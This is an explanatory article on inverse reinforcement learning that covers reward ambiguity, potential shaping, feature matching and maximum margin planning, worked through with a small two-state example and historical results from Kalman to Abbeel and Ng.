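# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward from demonstrations, the maximum-entropy method, and why many rewards fit the same behaviour

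## Rewards, policies and the inverse question

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, a numerical score of what it is trying to achieve, from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. One reason to use IRL is that rewards are hard to specify. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car merging into a congested freeway. A designer might award +1 for any action that brings the car's speed closer to that of the traffic and −1 for any action that does the opposite. This reward ignores the distance the car should keep from the vehicles ahead and behind, and the designer must balance each added term against the others by trial and error. IRL instead uses existing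 recordings of drivers on entry ramps to estimate the trade-off they were making between speed and safety.

Economists work on much the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both literatures in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and trace them to a common framework, the Markov decision process.

### The Markov decision process

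A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice made of states, actions, transition probabilities P, a reward r and a discount factor γ. At each step, the agent in state s picks an action a, receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Some authors let the reward depend on the state alone, others on the state and action, and others also on the next state. This choice affects how much an observer can learn about the reward from behaviour.

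The running example is an MDP with two states, A (home) and B (the office). The action "stay" keeps the agent where it is, and "move" always takes it to the other state. The agent receives a reward of 0 for any action in A and 1 for any action in B. The discount factor is 0.9.

A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action, and the example has four of these (two choices in A times two in B). Following a policy produces a path s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, with the discounted total

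r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains that a factor below 1 also keeps the total finite when the process never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

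The value V^π(s) is the expected discounted total from state s onwards under π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected total for an agent that takes action a first, whatever π prescribes, and follows π from then on. Values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation. The value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy may take and the states that may follow:

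V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′) ]

For a fixed policy this is a set of linear equations, one per state, with exactly one solution. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value in every state at once. Write V and Q, without a superscript, for the values under an optimal policy. Their Bellman equation has a maximum over actions in place of the average:

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

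Once Q is known, choosing an action with the largest Q in each state gives an optimal policy without further planning. If two actions tie, either is optimal.

### Solving the example

Suppose the agent moves in A and stays in B. In B it collects a reward of 1 at every step, so V(B) = 1 + 0.9 V(B), which gives V(B) = 10. In A it collects nothing and reaches B one step later, so V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

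This policy is optimal if switching to the other action for one step never raises the value. Staying in A for one step and then resuming the policy gives Q(A, stay) = 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is less than 9. Moving from B gives Q(B, move) = 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1, which is less than 10. The values 9 and 10 therefore satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, whose only solution is the optimal value function. Both alternatives are strictly worse, so no other policy is optimal. This agent, which moves in A and stays in B, is the expert whose behaviour an observer will later try to explain.

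| Action in A | Action in B | Value from A | Value from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | stay | 9 | 10 |
| stay | stay | 0 | 10 |
| move | move | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| stay | move | 0 | 1 |

Listing every policy quickly becomes impractical, since n states with two actions each allow 2ⁿ deterministic policies. Algorithms use the Bellman equation instead. Value iteration starts from any guess at V, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation and takes the result as the next guess. Starting from zero, the pair V(A), V(B) goes to 0 and 1, then 0.9 and 1.9, then 1.71 and 2.71, and approaches 9 and 10. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. This guarantees convergence, but Rawat and Rust warn that it also makes the method very slow when γ is close to 1. Even in this example, V(B) needs 22 rounds to come within 1 of its final value.

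### The forward and the inverse problem

The forward problem is to find an optimal policy given the states, the actions, P, γ and r. The inverse problem is to find r given the rest of the MDP and the behaviour of an observed agent, conventionally called the expert. In Arora and Doshi's definition, the learner receives either the expert's whole policy or a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the expert's states and actions without the rewards. The learner must then find the reward that best explains the policy or demonstrations.

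Even with two states, demonstrations can give the learner less information than the policy would. An expert who starts at home (A) moves to the office (B) and stays there, so the demonstration shows its choice in both states. An expert who starts at the office never leaves, so the demonstration doesn't show what it would do at home.

The classical version of the problem assumes that the learner knows P, sees every state and action correctly, and is watching someone who acts optimally. Rawat and Rust point out that an MDP generically has a single, deterministic optimal policy, whereas different people in the same recorded situation typically make different choices. Exact optimality cannot explain this variation, so many methods assume a soft-optimal policy, under which better actions are more likely but not certain.

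A recovered reward can be tested by solving the forward problem with it and comparing the resulting policy with the expert's. Counting the states in which the two policies agree can be misleading, because policies with the same count can earn very different amounts. A policy that stays in both states and a policy that moves in both states each agree with the expert in one state out of two, but from A the first earns 0 and the second earns 4.74. Arora and Doshi instead recommend measuring how much value the learner's policy loses relative to the expert's under the true reward. This calculation requires the true reward, so it is useful only for testing methods on known cases.

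### Copying the actions instead

A learner that only needs to act like the expert can do so without inferring a reward. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded state and action as a labelled example and fits a policy to them by supervised learning. If the policy assigns probabilities to actions, the fit minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, which makes them as probable as possible under the policy (*Physical AI*, 2026). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with IRL, which recovers a reward whose soft-optimal policy imitates the expert. In the two-state example, cloning produces a two-row table, "move" in A and "stay" in B, that matches the expert's behaviour exactly.

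Small errors in a cloned policy can compound through what is known as covariate shift. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, an error takes the agent to a state that the expert rarely or never visited, where there is little data and another error is more likely. Suppose the policy errs with a small probability ε at each of T steps, and an error ruins that step and every later one. An error at the first step ruins T steps, an error at the second ruins T − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is about εT²/2. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), quadratic growth is the worst case for plain cloning in discrete settings. In continuous control, such as guiding a robot arm, the growth can be exponential, and changing the learning procedure alone does not prevent this.

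It is less clear how much of this is due to cloning itself. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), cloning's losses rose strongly with the length of the task, even after adjusting for how accurately the policy predicted the expert's actions. Earlier experiments on similar tasks had found little such rise when the class of policies was rich enough to contain the expert's. The 2025 paper suggests that a class too limited to represent the expert's policy may cause more of the loss than a shortage of data. *Physical AI* also attributes failures to factors such as data coverage and training choices, and cites tasks that programs learned from human demonstrations when the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not.

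Cloning also usually takes less computation than IRL, because most IRL algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and improving a policy for the adjusted reward. A learner may have little reason to use IRL if it has plenty of data and will face the expert's own task in the expert's own environment.

### What a reward is good for

Some people want the reward for its own sake. In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) introduced the problem with modelling human and animal behaviour as one intended application. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Russell again list finding the reward that a natural system optimises as an aim, alongside the more practical one of acquiring an expert's skill. A reward that trades food against the risk of predators might explain an animal's movements, whereas a table of those movements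 would only describe them.

A reward can also be far shorter than the behaviour it produces. Ng and Russell called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). In chess, for example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, while a policy needs a move for every position. In an early and well-known application of IRL, researchers inferred an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight and used them to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Some recovered rewards are much larger, such as the one behind a route-recommendation system for Google Maps, which has 360 million parameters.

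The strongest practical argument for recovering a reward is transfer, the use of that reward to choose behaviour in an environment with different transitions. Suppose the two actions in the example swap their effects, so that "stay" moves the agent to the other state and "move" keeps it in place. The cloned policy still plays "move" in A, so it stays there forever and earns 0. From B it collects 1, crosses to A and earns nothing more. A learner with the reward solves the forward problem again, chooses "stay" in A and "move" in B, and recovers the old values of 9 and 10. Gammelli and colleagues give a more realistic example, a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A clone may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never reached. A learner that has inferred a preference for fast roads with few stop signs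 can plan a route from there.

Economists use the same reasoning to predict how people will respond to an untried change. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest tax rates on new cars, and the rate has varied so little that a statistical summary of past purchases could not show the effect of a cut. In a 2022 study that Rawat and Rust describe, Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the market would settle under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol leaves most citizens better off, raises total revenue from cars and reduces carbon dioxide emissions.

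The forecast in Denmark and the replanning in the swapped example both depend on having found the right reward, or at least one that leads to the same choices after the change. An observer of the two-state expert knows P and γ and sees the agent move in A and stay in B. A reward of 0 at home and 1 at the office fits this behaviour, but so does a reward of 0 everywhere. With zero reward everywhere, every policy earns 0, so every policy is optimal, including moving in A and staying in B.

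## The first formulations and the discovery of ambiguity, 1964 to 2000

### Kalman's inverse problem

Control engineers posed the inverse question decades before computer scientists did. In the early 1960s, much of control theory started from a performance index, a formula that scores how a system behaves over time, and derived the control law that minimises it. A control law is a rule for turning the system's state into a control signal. The theory gave no help with choosing the index. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, described designers who tried one index after another until the result looked good, which made the engineer's judgement the real criterion. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, reversed the problem by starting with a control law and seeking all the performance indices under which it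 is optimal.

Kalman kept to linear systems with constant coefficients, a single control variable and quadratic indices. The simplest case has one state variable, an error x that decays at rate a and responds to a control u, so that dx/dt = −ax + u. The observed law is u = −Kx. The index is the integral over time of Qx² + Ru², where Q is the weight on error and R the weight on control effort. Solving the control problem for this index gives the weights that fit the law:

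Q = R K(K + 2a)

With a = 1 and K = 2, Q must be 8 times R. Only this ratio is fixed, so Q = 8 and R = 1 fit the law, as do Q = 16 and R = 2.

Some stable laws are not optimal for any acceptable index. With a = 1 and K = −0.5 the error still dies away, but the formula gives a negative Q, which would count larger errors as an improvement. Kalman's general test uses the return difference, which is one plus the gain around the feedback loop. A stable law is optimal for some index of the permitted kind if and only if the magnitude of the return difference is at least one at every frequency. With one variable, this condition becomes K(K + 2a) ≥ 0. Engineers already valued feedback for making a system less sensitive to variations in its components, and Kalman presented the theorem as a link between that older view and the new theory of optimal control.

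The result depends heavily on which indices the analyst allows. Obermayer and Muckler pointed out that a suitable loss function can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear system whose control depends only on its current state is optimal for some quadratic index, if the index may contain just one extra kind of term, a product of state and control.

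Obermayer and Muckler also tried the inverse method on people. They took published mathematical models of human operators, who had tracked a moving signal by hand, and computed the index that each operator would have been minimising. There were too few equations to determine all the weights, so they set the weight on control effort to 1 and assumed that products of different state variables had zero weight. This left one unknown weight per state variable. Several of the computed weights were negative, and there was little consistency between conditions, most of which had only one subject. Possible explanations were that people minimise something other than a quadratic index, such as the absolute error, or that they respond to quantities missing from the fitted models. In one case, adding a moderate response to a missing variable made the weights positive.

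### From control laws to rewards

In July 1998, Russell put the question in terms of reinforcement learning, in a three-page abstract for a conference on computational learning theory. He cited similar work by economists, including Thomas Sargent's 1978 estimates of firms' demand for labour and a 1994 paper in which John Rust asked whether people behave as Bellman's theory of optimal choice predicts.

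Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave an exact description of the rewards that fit a given policy. Ng and Russell first took the expert's whole policy as known and assumed that the reward depends only on the state. Write r as a column of numbers, one for each state. Let P_expert be the matrix whose row s holds the probabilities of each next state when the expert acts in s. The Bellman equation for the expert's policy is then V = r + γP_expert V, and its solution is

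V = (I − γP_expert)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_expert + γ²P_expert² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an expert who starts in s. Multiplying these visits by the rewards gives the value.

As before, the policy is optimal exactly when no one-step change of action raises the value. Let P_a be the transition matrix for another action a. The agent receives r(s) whichever action it takes in s, so the immediate reward drops out of the comparison, as Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows line by line. What remains is the value of the next state, and the expert's action must do at least as well in every row:

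P_expert V ≥ P_a V

Substituting the formula for V gives Ng and Russell's condition, which must hold for every other action a:

(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

In the two-state example, the expert's next state is always B (the office), so both rows of P_expert are (0, 1). The alternative is to stay in A and move in B, which always leads to A, so both rows of P_a are (1, 0). With γ = 0.9, the inverse matrix has rows (1, 9) and (0, 10). An expert who starts in A spends one step there and a discounted total of 9 steps in B. Multiplying out the condition gives the same inequality for both states:

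r(B) − r(A) ≥ 0

Any state reward that is at least as high at the office as at home therefore explains the expert's behaviour. The true reward, 0 at home and 1 at the office, meets this condition, and so do −3 and −2, or 0 and 1,000. These rewards form the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards under which the observed policy is optimal. On a graph of r(A) against r(B), the set fills half the plane.

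Every constant reward, including zero, also satisfies the condition, because each row of a transition matrix sums to 1 and both sides of the comparison are then equal for any policy. For some policies, only constant rewards fit. If the expert had stayed wherever it started, the condition would require r(A) ≥ r(B) in one state and r(B) ≥ r(A) in the other, so the two rewards would have to be equal. An observer who allows constant rewards can therefore never rule out that an agent is maximising some reward, much as every control system is optimal if the loss function can be chosen freely.

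Requiring the expert's action to be strictly better removes the constant rewards but leaves the rest of the half-plane. Ng and Russell called the existence of such a large set of rewards "degeneracy" and treated it as a key issue in all their algorithms. In 2026, Rawat and Rust still listed it among the foundational problems that IRL shares with econometrics.

### Picking one reward by linear programming

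Ng and Russell narrowed the set with two preferences. The reward should make the expert's action clearly better than the next best one, and the reward should be small. For a finite set of states, their method chooses r to maximise

Σₛ minₐ [(P_expert − P_a)(I − γP_expert)⁻¹ r](s) − λ Σₛ |r(s)|

subject to the optimality condition and an upper limit on the size of each reward. The first sum adds up the margins between the expert's action and its closest competitor in each state. Without a limit on the rewards, doubling r would double the margins and the problem would have no maximum. The second sum, weighted by λ, is a penalty on the total size of the rewards. As The Gradient explains, this form of penalty favours rewards that are zero in most states. The minimum and the absolute values can both be rewritten as linear inequalities with extra variables, so standard linear-programming software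 can solve the problem efficiently.

In the two-state example, suppose that each reward must lie between −1 and 1. The margin is r(B) − r(A) in both states, so the quantity to maximise is

2(r(B) − r(A)) − λ(|r(A)| + |r(B)|)

For λ below 2, the answer is −1 at home and 1 at the office. For λ above 2, the penalty outweighs the margin and the answer is zero everywhere. The true reward of 0 and 1 is optimal only at λ = 2, where it ties with many others, including the zero reward. Getting −1 and 1 instead is harmless here, because it is the true reward doubled and then reduced by 1, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But the two preferences select a reward for convenience, and the expert's behaviour contains no evidence for either of them. Later methods replaced them with other rules for picking one reward.

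A table with one reward per state is impractical when the state is, say, a position and a speed, so Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features, r(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …. A policy's value is then the same weighted sum of the values it would have if each feature alone were the reward. The unknown weights still enter linearly, so linear programming still applies. The program checks the optimality condition only at a sample of states. There may be no weights that satisfy this condition exactly, so the method allows violations but counts them double, as Martin notes in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, a margin of 3 adds 3 to the objective, while a shortfall of 3 subtracts 6.

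Both methods require the expert's whole policy. When the observer has only demonstrations, Ng and Russell's algorithm compares the expert with a growing list of other policies:

1. Estimate the expert's feature counts, the discounted totals of each feature, from the demonstrations. Start the list with a random policy and estimate its feature counts by simulation.
2. Choose weights, within fixed limits, that make the expert's estimated value exceed the values of the listed policies by as much as possible.
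3. Find an optimal policy for the resulting reward and add it to the list.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

Suppose the features in the two-state example record whether the agent is in A or in B, and every path starts in A. The expert's feature counts are 1 and 9. If the first policy on the list always stays in A, its counts are 10 and 0. The expert's total reward exceeds that policy's by 9(w_B − w_A), and with weights between −1 and 1 this difference is largest when w_A = −1 and w_B = 1. The optimal policy for that reward is to move in A and stay in B, so the algorithm matches the expert after one round. Every policy's two counts add up to 10, so adding the same constant to both weights never changes a comparison between policies.

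Ng and Russell tested their methods on three small problems with known rewards. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, describes the set-ups and reproduces them in code:

| Problem | Set-up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid | The agent crosses from the lower-left to the upper-right square; each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction | The recovered reward was close to the true one |
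| Mountain car | A car must reach the top of a hill, at a cost of 1 per step; the recovered reward depends on position, through 26 bell-shaped features | The recovered reward captured the structure of the true one |
| Continuous grid | The agent moves 0.2 at a time, with noise, in a unit square; the true reward is 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere; the method sees only sampled paths | The method found reasonable solutions |

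These results show that the calculations work, but the tests favoured the method. In the discrete grid, Ng and Russell used a reward that, as The Gradient notes, is given in only one state. A penalty that favours rewards concentrated in a few states suits that problem well, but it would have no such advantage if the expert's true reward were spread across many states.

### The potential-shaping theorem

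Ng and Russell had already helped find another source of ambiguity while working on a different problem. Reinforcement learning can be slow when the reward comes only at the end of a task, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way as hints. A badly chosen hint can change what the agent learns to do. Klassen (2016), in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

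Klassen gives a simple version in which every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step forward. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, for a total of 1, so an agent that doesn't discount later rewards does best by repeating the two steps forever. Subtracting 3 for each step back removes the incentive, because the added rewards then cancel on any round trip.

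Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalised this remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their method, potential shaping, uses any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. It adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward whenever the agent goes from s to s′. They proved that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

The proof starts from the Bellman optimality equation for the original reward, which may depend on the next state as well:

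Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) to the reward and subtract it again inside the maximum, which changes nothing overall:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

Now define Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes the Bellman optimality equation for the shaped reward, with Q′ in place of Q. That equation has only one solution, so Q′ must be the optimal action value under the shaped reward. In any given state, Q′ and Q differ by the same amount, Φ(s), for every action. The best actions are therefore the same. ∎

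Adding up the shaping terms along a path shows why this works. The total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only −Φ(s₀) remains. All paths from the same starting state therefore gain or lose the same amount. Shaping lowers the value of every policy in state s by Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other change, apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the MDP.

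The theorem was good news for designers, who could add hints safely. For an observer trying to infer a reward, it means that every candidate brings with it a whole family of others, one for each choice of potential. Take Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 in the two-state example:

| State and action | Next state | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, move | B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
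| A, stay | A | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| B, stay | B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
| B, move | A | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | −9 |

Under the true reward, the agent earns 1 for every step at the office. Under the shaped reward, it earns 9 for travelling there, nothing for being there, and loses 9 for leaving. An observer might say that the first agent wants to be at the office and the second enjoys travelling there, but both behave the same way. The value of A stays at 9 and the value of B falls from 10 to 0, while the expert's action remains better than the alternative by 0.9 in each state.

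Shaped rewards like this one depend on the action as well as the state, so they lie outside the half-plane found earlier. With state-action rewards, the feasible reward set consists of every reward of the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − g(s, a)

Here V can be any function of the state. The gap g(s, a) is the loss from choosing a instead of the expert's action, so it is zero for the expert's action and can be any nonnegative number for the others. For any such V and g, the expert's action attains the maximum in the Bellman equation, so the expert's policy is optimal. Changing V while keeping the gaps fixed is potential shaping. The true reward in the example has V = (9, 10) and gaps of 0.9, and the shaped one has V = (9, 0) and the same gaps. The behaviour of an exactly optimal expert also doesn't determine the size of the gaps, since the expert never takes the worse action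 whether it would lose 0.9 or 500. If the agent is soft-optimal with a known temperature, its choice probabilities determine the gaps, and shaping is the only ambiguity left.

### When the environment changes

The two agents in the example would behave identically as long as the environment stays the same. Now suppose the two actions swap effects in A only, so "stay" takes the agent to the office and "move" keeps it at home.

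An agent with the true reward plans again and chooses "stay" in A, which now takes it to B, where it remains. The values are still 9 and 10. An agent with the table of shaped rewards still earns 9 for choosing "move" in A, but that action now leaves it in A. It can therefore collect 9 at every step, for a total of 9/(1 − 0.9) = 90. Even if it starts in B, it does better to leave. It loses 9 by leaving and then collects 9 a step in A, for a total of −9 + 0.9 × 90 = 72, whereas staying in B forever earns 0. Measured by the true reward, this agent earns a total of 0 from A and 1 from B.

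The theorem still holds, but the agent has applied it to the wrong table. The 9 for "move" in A was a reward for arriving at the office. Writing it as a reward for a state and an action required averaging the potential of the next state over the old transition probabilities:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P_old(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

After the swap, the table still contains the old average. If the agent instead computes the shaping term from the state it actually reaches, "move" in A earns 0 and "stay" in A earns 9. The agent then goes to the office and stays there, because the proof holds for any transition probabilities as long as the shaping term uses the same probabilities.

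A different potential makes the recovered reward no more useful than a copy of the expert's actions. If Φ equals the optimal values, 9 and 10, the shaped reward is 0 for each of the expert's actions and −0.9 for each alternative. An agent that keeps these rewards after the swap avoids every penalty by repeating the old actions, so it chooses "move" in A and stays at home, as a cloned policy would. The rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly but contain no information about why the expert went to the office.

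Restricting the reward to states, as Ng and Russell did, prevents these failures in the two-state example. Any reward with r(B) above r(A) still sends the agent to the office after the swap. The restriction is not enough with more states. Suppose there is also a café, C, and the agent can go from any of the three places to any other, or stay put. If the expert always chooses the office, the optimality condition requires r(B) to be at least as large as r(A) and r(C), but does not constrain how r(A) compares with r(C). Rewards of 0 at home, 1 at the office and 0.5 at the café fit the expert's behaviour, and so do 0.5, 1 and 0. If the office closes, the first reward sends the agent to the café and the second sends it home.

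## Choosing one reward among many, 2004 to 2007

An observer who has only seen the expert go to the office cannot tell whether the expert would rather be at home or at the café. Abbeel and Ng showed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that a learner can do nearly as well as the expert without answering that question, if it faces the same task in the same environment.

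### Matching the expert's feature counts

Suppose the true reward is r(s) = w·φ(s), a weighted sum of k known features between 0 and 1, with unknown weights w. Write μ(π) for the feature counts of a policy:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The expectation also averages over starting states. The policy's value is then w·μ(π). Let μ_E be the expert's feature counts, and suppose that a learner finds a policy whose counts lie within a distance ε of them. If w has length at most 1, then

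|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. ∎

The bound holds for every such w, so the learner doesn't need to know which one is true. The expert doesn't have to be optimal either. If the features describe the true reward only approximately, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the error.

Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm finds a matching policy. It relies on mixed policies, which pick one policy at random at the start of a run and follow it throughout. The counts of a mixed policy are the weighted average of the counts of its components. The algorithm keeps track of a point m, which starts at the counts of an arbitrary policy:

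1. Set w = μ_E − m. If the length of w is at most ε, go to step 4.
2. Find an optimal policy for the reward w·φ and compute its counts.
3. Draw a line from m to those counts, move m to the point on the line nearest to μ_E, and return to step 1.
4. Find the mixture of all the policies so far whose counts come closest to μ_E.

The distance shrinks because w points from m towards the expert's counts. The new policy is optimal for w, so it scores at least as well as the expert and lies at least as far in that direction. The line towards it must therefore pass closer to μ_E than m does. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

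k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) )

An example with more than one round uses the same three places, with γ = 0.9 and a feature for each place that records whether the agent is there. The expert starts at home every day. It then goes to the office on half the days and to the café on the other half, and stays there. Its counts for home, office and café are 1, 4.5 and 4.5. The first policy stays at home, so its counts are 10, 0 and 0.

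| Round | Distance from expert | Weights (home, office, café) | Optimal policy | Its counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0 | −9, 4.5, 4.5 | go to the office (tied with the café) | 1, 9, 0 |
| 2 | 5.5 | −2.25, −2.25, 4.5 | go to the café | 1, 0, 9 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −1.21, 0.87, 0.35 | go to the office | 1, 9, 0 |

After two rounds the list contains the office and café policies, and an equal mixture of them matches the expert exactly. The weights never settle on what the expert wants. In round 2 they rank the office no higher than home, although this expert never stays at home. The algorithm uses them only to find the next policy to add to the list. Abbeel and Ng state that their method may not recover the true reward, and the 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues likewise presents feature matching as a replacement for finding w. The drawback is that a policy that matches the feature counts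 in one environment may not transfer to another, because feature counts depend on the transition probabilities.

### The grid world and the driving simulator

Abbeel and Ng first tested the method on grids of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions with one feature each. About a tenth of the regions carried a positive reward, and each move had a 30% chance of going in a random direction. Their method needed only a few demonstrations to approach the expert's performance. A program that copied the expert's action in every square it had seen, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations. Two other programs, which learned a single rule of action for each region, never reached the expert's level because the best action varies within a region.

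These results are much better than the theory guarantees. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations is 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 64 features, a 5% chance of failure and an error of a tenth of the largest possible value, the bound is about 100,000 demonstrations. But the grid also suited the method, since the features described the true reward exactly.

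In the second experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The car moved at 56 miles per hour, faster than all the other traffic, and could change lanes or leave the road. The learner used 15 features describing the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. The table shows shares of driving time, with the demonstration first and the learned policy second.

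| Style | Colliding | In the right lane | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% / 0.01% | 60% / 60% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% / 13.3% | 47% / 58% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% / 0% | 71% / 74% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% / 5.7% | 29% / 27% | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% / 5.4% | 0% / 0% | 0.009 |

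The last two demonstrations contain the same share of collisions, but the driver collides deliberately in one and incidentally in the other. The weight on collisions is more than ten times larger in the deliberate case, though the theory does not guarantee that the algorithm found the driver's motives. Abbeel and Ng also chose each policy by inspecting the candidates from 30 rounds. They had no record of a true reward, so they could not measure how much value the learner lost.

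Syed and Schapire pointed out another drawback of matching in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*. A learner that matches the expert does about as well as the expert under every w, so it does badly whenever the expert does. They assumed that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad, though not how much it matters, and looked for the policy with the largest guaranteed advantage over the expert. Suppose time at the office is the only feature, the designer knows it is good, and the expert goes there on half its days. Matching gives a count of 4.5, while Syed and Schapire's learner goes every day and gets 9. The improvement comes from the designer's knowledge, because the demonstrations alone don't show that the days at home were mistakes.

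### Maximum margin planning

Robot builders often want the reward itself, because the robot must plan paths over terrain that the expert never crossed. In a typical outdoor robot, one program turns sensor data into features such as slope and vegetation, and another plans the lowest-cost path. Engineers usually write the conversion from features to costs by hand. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) presented a method that learns this conversion from example paths on several maps.

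Their method looks for weights under which each demonstrated path beats every alternative, and by more when the alternative is very different. The difference is a loss L(π), for example the number of places the path visits that the expert's path did not. A path that leaves the expert's for a few squares needs to score only slightly worse, while a path of the same length that shares almost no squares with it must score much worse. By this count, a path running just beside the expert's is as different as a distant one. Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results by smoothing the loss so that nearby paths cost less. With n demonstrations, and in its simplest form, the method chooses w to minimise

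(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ [ max_π ( w·μᵢ(π) + Lᵢ(π) ) − w·μᵢ ]

Here μᵢ is the vector of feature counts for demonstration i, μᵢ(π) is the same vector for another path π on the same map, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The bracket is zero if the demonstration scores better than every other path by the full margin. Otherwise, it is the largest shortfall.

To reduce the total, the algorithm adds the loss to the current reward and uses a planner to find the path that scores best. Adding the loss raises the scores of bad paths, so the demonstrated path has to outscore them by a margin. The algorithm then moves the weights towards the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the planner's path. Any fast planner works, including an ordinary shortest-path search on a road network, as in the version in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023).

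In one test, Ratliff and colleagues drew a single path along a road on a satellite image, and the learned costs kept the planner on roads in a separate region. When they drew a single path through trees, the planner learned to keep to the trees. In another test, on laser data from a helicopter, they compared the method with a classifier that predicted the expert's next step. The classifier was right 70 to 85% of the time, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly. Costs learned from hand-labelled regions also did worse than the margin method, even though the person labelling them had already seen the maps that method produced. Ratliff and colleagues wanted paths like the expert's, and treated the MDP as a convenient way to generate them. They did not claim that the learned costs were the expert's own.

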